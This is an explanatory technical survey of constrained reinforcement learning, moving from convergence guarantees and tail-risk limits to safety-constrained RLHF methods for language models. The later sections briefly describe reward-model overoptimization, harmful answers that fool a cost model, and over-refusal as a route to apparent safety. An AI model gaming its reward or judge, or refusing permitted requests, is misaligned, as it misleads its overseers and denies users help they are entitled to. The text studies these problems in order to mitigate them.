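Last-iterate convergence is a guarantee for the final policy. The main obstacle is that all road policies have the same Lagrangian value at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier does not determine p = 0.4.

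A common solution is to reward randomness. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the designer adds τ times the entropy to the Lagrangian, the best road policy at price λ is unique:

p = 1/(1 + exp((5λ − 4)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.808 gives p = 0.4. Lowering the multiplier by 0.01 raises p to 0.52, and raising it by 0.01 lowers p to 0.29. With τ = 0.01, the multiplier that gives p = 0.4 is 0.801, and the same errors change p to 0.99 and 0.004. A small τ therefore makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier, while a large τ can pull the policy away from the best one in larger problems. Algorithms therefore need a small τ and a very accurate multiplier, which slows convergence.

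Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add entropy and a small quadratic term in the multiplier, and update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed. They prove that the final policy approaches an optimal one. If the weights on the extra terms are fixed, a small error remains. With both weights at 0.1, the road agent settles at p = 0.416, with a mean damage of 2.08, above the limit of 2. They suggest tightening the constraint slightly to prevent such violations. With a limit of 1.9, the mean damage would be 1.98.

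A second method in the same paper uses no entropy and is "optimistic", which means that it extrapolates the next gradient from the last two. In the multiplier update, this changes the excess Δₜ to 2Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁. Over time, these terms add up to the running total of the excess plus its current value, which is the integral-plus-proportional control that stopped the oscillation in the PID example. The error then shrinks by a constant factor in each round. However, that factor depends on features of the problem, and these can make the bound arbitrarily weak, according to Lu and colleagues' October preprint.

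A quadratic penalty can also break the tie. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, a preprint from May, combine such a penalty with a multiplier. For the road, their objective at multiplier λ is

6 + 4p − (β/2) max(0, 5p − 2 + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β),

where β is the penalty weight. At λ = 0.8 only p = 0.4 maximises this. Starting from λ = 0 with β = 1, the agent first settles at a mean damage of 2.8. The multiplier then rises by half the excess times β, to 0.4, and the damage falls to 2.4, then to 2.2 and 2.1. A fixed penalty would leave the damage at 2.8. The theorem covers policies stored as tables and so-called log-linear policies. Tests with neural networks on simulated robots gave results comparable to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but the theorem does not apply to those networks.

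The October preprint starts from dual descent with entropy. Finding the best policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm takes only one natural-gradient step per value. The preprint proves that one step is enough if the multiplier changes slowly, because the best policy then changes slowly too and the agent can keep up with it. At the end, the algorithm fixes the multiplier and takes more policy steps to produce the policy for deployment. The "last iterate" is therefore a policy trained separately at the final multiplier, and this stage is required.

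Lu and colleagues compare published guarantees by the number of gradient evaluations needed for an error of ε in both reward and constraint. The table lists some of these, without logarithmic factors. "Coverage" means runs can start in every state, and "nested" means the agent must solve an inner problem accurately before each update of the Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Factor for halving ε | Conditions |
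|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and others, 2022 | 1/ε² | 4 | coverage, nested |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023, with entropy | 1/ε⁶ | 64 | coverage, one limit |
| Müller and others, 2024 | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 | runs of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | 1/ε⁶ | 64 | coverage, nested |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, nested | 1/ε² | 4 | nested |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, one step per price | 1/ε³·⁵ | about 11 | good initial policy |

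The initial policy in the last row must be close to the best one for the initial Lagrange multiplier, and finding such a policy takes a modest number of extra steps. From an arbitrary initial policy, the rate is 1/ε⁵. The October theorems assume exact gradients, and estimating them from runs would require more computation. The comparison also comes from a paper that proposes one of the competing methods. Still, removing the coverage condition is useful because few real systems can start in every state.

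### Deterministic final policies

A policy with a last-iterate guarantee usually still randomises. Many engineers want a deterministic policy, so that it is reliable and they can trace its decisions. In the preprint *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues train a policy with random noise added to its actions or parameters, then switch the noise off. They prove that, under certain conditions on the noise, the resulting policy approaches the best deterministic one.

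The proof assumes that gradient domination holds for every value of the Lagrange multiplier and that the constrained problem has a saddle point, which implies a zero duality gap. In the road example, limiting the search to deterministic policies would violate the saddle-point assumption, because the best deterministic policy within the damage limit earns 6, while the dual optimum is 7.6. A controller that sets a continuous quantity may avoid this problem. For example, if damage rises more and more steeply with a vehicle's speed, one moderate speed can be better than choosing at random between fast and slow.

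When the agent estimates gradients from samples, the number of updates needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε⁴ under a strong form of gradient domination and as 1/ε⁶ under a weaker one. Montenegro and colleagues cite an earlier method that learns a deterministic policy directly and needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁸ samples. At that rate, halving the error takes about 262,000 times as much data. The newer bound on violations counts only the excess over the limit, so a training run that ends below the limit cannot offset one that ends above it. But the bound applies to the average over possible training runs, so any single run could still end with a larger violation.

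### Samples, and limits with no tolerance

Ding and colleagues' 2022 paper bounds the number of sampled runs as well as the number of updates. Its natural-gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs, compared with 1/ε⁶ in the 2020 analysis. These figures hold if the average cost may exceed the limit by ε.

A designer who will accept no excess can train with a slightly lower limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) builds such a margin into a primal-dual method, and Montenegro and colleagues point out that their algorithm needs no other change. A margin of m lowers the best reward by about λ*m, where λ* is the best multiplier. Ding and colleagues prove that

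λ* ≤ (J* − J̄)/ξ,

where J̄ is the return of a policy that stays below the limit by ξ. The long road has J̄ = 6 and stays below the damage limit by 2, so the bound is (7.6 − 6)/2 = 0.8, which is exactly the right price. A margin of 0.1 would therefore cost 0.08 in mean reward.

A smaller margin sacrifices less reward but requires more data. At p = 0.4, estimating the mean damage to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 37,000 trips, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 3.7 million. If accidents were 100 times rarer and 100 times worse, the mean would be the same, but estimating it to within 0.1 would take 3.8 million trips. The margin must also fit between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. If even the safest policy's cost is close to the limit, the designer needs very precise estimates to tell whether any policy is feasible.

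### Safety during training

A guarantee for the final policy does not restrict the damage that earlier policies do. Of the methods described above, CPO has a bound for every update, but the bound is usually too loose to help. The log barrier needs a starting policy strictly within the constraint limit.

To be safe from the first trip, an agent needs some prior knowledge. Suppose the road agent doesn't know the accident rate, but does know that the long road is safe and that an accident never causes more than 50 damage. It can start with p = 0.04, since its mean damage would be at most 0.04 × 50 = 2 even if every short trip ended in an accident. After about 2,500 trips, it will have taken the short road about 100 times and had about ten accidents. It can then be 95% confident that the accident rate is below roughly 16%, so it can raise p to about 0.25. The mean damage has stayed within the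 limit throughout, even though about ten accidents have happened.

An agent that knew neither fact could not guarantee anything about its first trip. It could still have a bound on strong regret, which limits the total excess over training. Such a bound may be acceptable if damage is repairable and adds up, as with wear on a machine, but it is much less useful if a single bad policy could do irreversible harm.

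### Limits on tails and probabilities

For limits on CVaR and on the probability of a large cost, Chow and colleagues proved convergence only to a local optimum, as Ding and colleagues pointed out in 2022. This guarantee can be weak, as the road agent stuck at a CVaR of 50 showed.

Part of the difficulty disappears if the designer fixes the reserve ν, as Bäuerle and Ott do when CVaR is the objective. A limit of β on CVaR then becomes

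E[max(D − ν, 0)] ≤ (1 − α)(β − ν).

When the state includes the running total, the left side is an expected cost. For each ν, the problem is therefore a CMDP on the enlarged states, and a linear programme can find its global optimum. One can solve it for many values of ν and keep the best result. If the total can take only finitely many values, trying those is enough, because the value at risk of the best policy is one of them.

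Suppose the road agent makes two trips and the CVaR of the total damage must be at most 55. The total can be 0, 50 or 100.

- With ν = 0, the mean damage must be at most 0.05 × 55 = 2.75. The agent can take 0.55 short trips on average and earns 14.2.
- With ν = 50, the mean excess over 50 must be at most 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the probability of two accidents must be at most 0.5%. The agent takes the short road on the first day. On the second day it does so again if there was no accident, and with probability 0.5 if there was one. It earns 19.8.
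- With ν = 100, the right side is negative, so no policy is feasible.

The second policy is the global optimum, and its CVaR is exactly 55. A search that considered only ν = 0 would find a policy with 5.6 less reward. Chance constraints are even simpler because they have no reserve to search over. The method is practical only for small problems with known transition probabilities, because the number of possible totals can double with every step.

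### Hard problems and approximations

Better algorithms cannot remove every such obstacle unless P = NP. Prashanth and Fu report that mean-variance problems are NP-hard, and a small example shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent receives a fixed payment of 22 or chooses any of the numbers 3, 7, 12 and 20 and receives their sum. The variance is zero only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly 22, as 3, 7 and 12 do. Deciding whether a long list of numbers contains a selection with a given sum is a standard NP-hard problem, so deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is also NP-hard.

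Chance constraints lead to a similar problem. Suppose an agent passes 50 items one by one and may take any of them, each with a fixed reward and cost. If the permitted probability of exceeding the budget is zero, the agent has to find the most valuable selection that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard. An exact method that tracks the running total may have to distinguish 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, totals.

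Rounding makes the problem manageable. If the budget is 100 and an overrun of 1 is acceptable, the agent can round each cost down to a multiple of 0.02. Over 50 items, this lowers the total cost by at most 1 and leaves only about 5,000 possible totals. The best policy for the rounded costs earns at least as much as the best policy for the true costs, because rounding down never excludes a selection that fits the budget. McMahan's approximation scheme from 2025 gives this type of guarantee for a much broader class of problems, including those with chance constraints and deterministic policies. If the transition probabilities are known, a designer who can tolerate a small overrun can therefore solve many problems that are intractable with an exact limit.

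The table lists the main guarantees by the policy to which they apply.

| Setting | Guarantee | Policy covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, all policies (Paternain and colleagues) | No duality gap | None, only the optimal value | Bounded rewards and costs, Slater's condition |
| Expected cost, dual descent (Paternain and colleagues) | Dual value close to the optimum | None, only the dual value | Nearly global maximisation at every price |
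| Expected cost, natural gradient (Ding and colleagues, 2022) | Error proportional to 1/√T | Random mixture of all rounds | Slater's condition, exact advantages |
| Expected cost, one policy step per price (Lu and colleagues, October 2026) | Error ε after about 1/ε³·⁵ gradients | Final policy, after extra steps at a fixed price | Slater's condition, exact gradients, good initial policy |
| Expected cost, noise switched off (Montenegro and colleagues) | Approaches the best deterministic policy | Final deterministic policy | Saddle point, gradient domination, suitable noise |
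| Expected cost, log barrier | Expected cost within the limit | Every training policy | Start strictly inside the limit, small steps |
| CVaR or chance constraint, policy gradient (Chow and colleagues) | Local optimum | Policy to which training converges | Smooth policies, shrinking step sizes at separate speeds |
| CVaR, search over the reserve | Global optimum | Computed policy, which tracks the running total | Known transition probabilities, few possible totals |
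| Chance constraints and deterministic policies (McMahan) | Error of at most ε in reward or constraint, not both | Computed policy | Known transition probabilities |

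## Limits and fixed penalties in language-model training

Researchers have tried both a limit on harm and a fixed penalty for it in training language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

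In MDP terms, the language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds a word or part of a word, and the reward arrives when the answer ends. Most versions also subtract β × KL(π, π_ref) from the reward, where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. This penalty keeps the model from producing odd text that scores well.

What is most helpful isn't always harmless. If someone asks for help with a crime, a complete answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. A single reward has to trade one against the other. With a separate cost model that scores harm, training becomes a CMDP:

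maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is the prompt, y the answer, R the reward and C the cost. The averages run over prompts, which act as starting states, as well as over answers. Each state contains the whole text so far, so the agent needs no extra memory to keep track of what it has already written.

### Learning the cost from people

Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced this formulation in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

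The cost model learns from the safety rankings and the labels together. Suppose y₁ is the more harmful of two answers, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)).

The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other. The remaining terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Rankings alone would determine only the differences between costs, so the labels of harmful and safe are needed to make zero a meaningful limit.

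Cost is still not measured in units of damage. Under the label terms alone, σ(C) estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, so a cost of −5 corresponds to 0.7% and a cost of −10 to 0.005%. Lowering one answer's cost from −5 to −10 hardly changes its probability of harm, but it lets the costs of other answers rise by a total of 5 without changing the average.

### The multiplier and the fixed weights

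Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Their method is primal-dual, with an unusual multiplier update:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d),

where C̄ is a moving average of the cost and α a step size. The multiplier never reaches zero, and it moves slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 5 above the limit, it takes six updates to rise from 0.5 to above 1, but nearly 50 to get there from 0.1. A low starting value can therefore leave harmful answers almost unpenalised for some time. Dai and colleagues started at 1, 0.5 and 1 in three rounds of training, but the data, the starting model and other settings changed between rounds, so the results don't isolate the effect. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images.

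The language model was Alpaca-7B, a small model already trained to follow instructions. Over the three rounds, the share of its answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the limit alone, because from the second round on the team added prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

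A more direct test compared training under the limit, using the adjusted multiplier, with training on the reward R − νC, using seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the answers. They were less harmless with weights of 0.01 and 0.5, and less helpful with weights of 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted multiplier.

This is no evidence that a limit can select a policy that no price can. The KL penalty gives every multiplier a single best policy,

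π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β),

just as the entropy term did for the road agent. For the same β, the right fixed weight would thus give the same optimal language model as the limit. The grid may have missed that weight, which could lie between 2 and 5, for example. A changing weight may also help training along the way.

### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose the average cost may be at most 0, and three models each answer the same three prompts.

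| Model | Cost, prompt 1 | Cost, prompt 2 | Cost, prompt 3 | Average cost | Average of max(C, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |

Model A meets the limit even though its third answer is the most harmful of all nine, because its very safe first answer more than offsets it. Model C fails the limit, although its worst answer is milder. A also looks safer than B by average cost, although B gives no harmful answer.

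Markov's inequality cannot bound the share of harmful answers here, because it requires nonnegative costs. If 90% of a model's answers are harmful, with a cost of 1 each, and the rest have a cost of −9, the average cost is 0 and the model meets a limit of 0.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer gets no credit for being even safer. In each batch, RePO scores answers with a cost of at most zero only on helpfulness, and gives the others an additional penalty of λ times their cost.

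Each update increases the multiplier by a step size times the average of max(C, 0). This average is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall, and Peng and colleagues therefore cap it. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, RePO penalizes harm above zero with a fixed weight. They also point out that strict limits probably violate Slater's condition, in which case the theorem that CMDPs have no duality gap doesn't apply.

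The RePO paper compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains on preference pairs for one goal and then the other, and balances the two with a coefficient set by hand.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
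| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The second row shows compensation, with an average cost far below zero even though more than 9% of answers are unsafe by the same cost model. RePO does best on every measure in the table, and its average reward is no lower than the starting models'. For Alpaca, however, Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had trained and released, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. They trained all three Llama models themselves, so that comparison is fairer.

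### Dependence on the starting model

Peng and colleagues also began training from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with an algorithm that limits the average cost made the model no safer. This is expected, because the multiplier falls while the average is below the limit. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers when started from the same model.

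The result could come from gradient methods' dependence on the starting policy or from a change in the objective. In RLHF, the starting model usually also serves as π_ref, which is part of the objective, so even a perfect solver would return different language models from different starts. Experiments that change the starting model and π_ref together can't show how much of the difference is due to local optima.

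### Limits on the tail of harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires that the model do so with high confidence. This addresses error in estimating the average, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of answers stays within, which is the VaR at level q. Their constraint is

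∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) say which parts of the distribution matter. Equal weights cover all of it, and weights that are zero below α and 1/(1 − α) above it correspond to CVaR.

The aim is stochastic dominance, meaning the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile q. But the constraint counts only improvements. For example, if the reference model's costs are −2, 0 and 2 with equal probability and the new model's are −32, 0 and 20, the left side with equal weights is 30/3 = 10. This satisfies a κ of 10, although the highest cost has risen from 2 to 20. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires such deteriorations to vanish, and say that they typically approach zero near the end of training. CVaR weights rule out this example because they give the lowest costs no weight, but an improvement in one part of the tail can still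 satisfy the constraint while another part gets worse.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three random seeds per method. With CVaR weights, the cost model rated 97% of answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. As expected, the average cost was slightly higher than under Safe RLHF and the CVaR was lower, but the answers also tended to score lower on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model's answer more harmless in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, with the rest tied. This difference is too small to mean much, because the standard deviations across seeds were about 7 points. Two other weightings that emphasise the tail had clearer leads, of 8 and 10 points.

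A limit on tail risk is useful only if the model can be safe and helpful at once. In simulated navigation, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* found that the return collapsed before tail risk came within the budget, because safe runs had low returns or were too rare. A language model can nearly always stay safe by refusing, so the corresponding danger is that it refuses too much.

Tail risk can also go into the objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that maximises the CVaR of the reward instead of its mean. The method needs no threshold for harm, but unless the reward includes harm, the answers with the lowest reward may be the least helpful rather than the most harmful.

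### Finding the price without online training

Safe RLHF must repeatedly generate answers, score them and adjust the multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids this by finding the multiplier first. Substituting the best policy for a given λ into the Lagrangian gives

D(λ) = λd + β E[ log E_ref exp((R − λC)/β) ],

where the inner average is over the reference model's answers to a prompt and the outer one over prompts. This function is convex in λ. A designer can score a fixed collection of reference answers, minimise D, and train the language model once at the resulting price. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring answers then dominate the inner average.

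*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs for its three trained models. Its own method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to preference pairs by supervised learning. SACPO also relies on DPO. It met its cost limit of 0 on Alpaca but exceeded the same limit on Llama, where the average cost was 4.12.

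Other work changes the multiplier or drops it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses an optimistic update, like the one that damps oscillation in driving, to obtain a convergence guarantee for the final model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost during text generation.

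### Limits on an imperfect reward

A limit can also guard against faults in the reward model. If training pushes the model's reward score too high, people may start to rate its answers worse, for example because they have become wordy. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply's, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers measured quality by averaging other automatic scores.

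In training on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. The reward value at which quality peaked is called a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of reward values differed from the two separate proxy points. Fitting a surface to the results gave an estimate of that combination.

They then made closeness to the original model the objective and required each reward to reach its proxy point. One version treated these points as minimums, and the other treated them as exact targets. With exact targets, a multiplier can become negative, which pushes a reward back down after it overshoots. Both versions beat fixed weights over five seeds, even though the fixed weights had the same number of preliminary runs for tuning. The exact-target version was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

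The thresholds needed tuning too, since values 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find them during a single training run, using a local search. One run ended at a local maximum while others found the global one, so the choice of thresholds can itself have local optima. All their methods also need some access to the true measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which later tested the approach, used a second, "gold" model for this.

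### The cost model as judge

The cost model is also an imperfect proxy. In Safe RLHF, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85.8% of test answers and with their rankings on 70.4% of pairs. An improvement from 93% to 97% safe answers is smaller than the 14.2% disagreement on safety labels. The cost model may also be less accurate on the trained model's own answers, because training favours answers with a low estimated cost, including harmful ones that the cost model mistakes for safe. *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplies data for several of these cost models, also uses a cost model to show that Safe RLHF reduces harm.

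A different judge can change the ranking of methods. In Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca, Safe RLHF is safer than SACPO according to the cost model, but less safe according to GPT-4. The two judges were given mostly different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the judge. GPT-4 may also share some of the cost model's errors. The human labels in Dai and colleagues' experiment are better evidence, although they cover only single-turn answers to prompts that the same team assembled.

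Tail limits depend most on the cost model's highest scores. Going by the label terms alone, costs of 6 and 12 correspond to probabilities of harm of 99.8% and 99.999%, so an answer with a cost of 12 is only slightly more certain to be harmful than one with a cost of 6. The rankings add some information about severity, but they only compare answers to the same prompt. The training doesn't ensure that an answer that helps someone build a weapon gets a higher cost than an insult in reply to a different prompt, so a CVaR limit on this cost doesn't necessarily limit the most serious harm.
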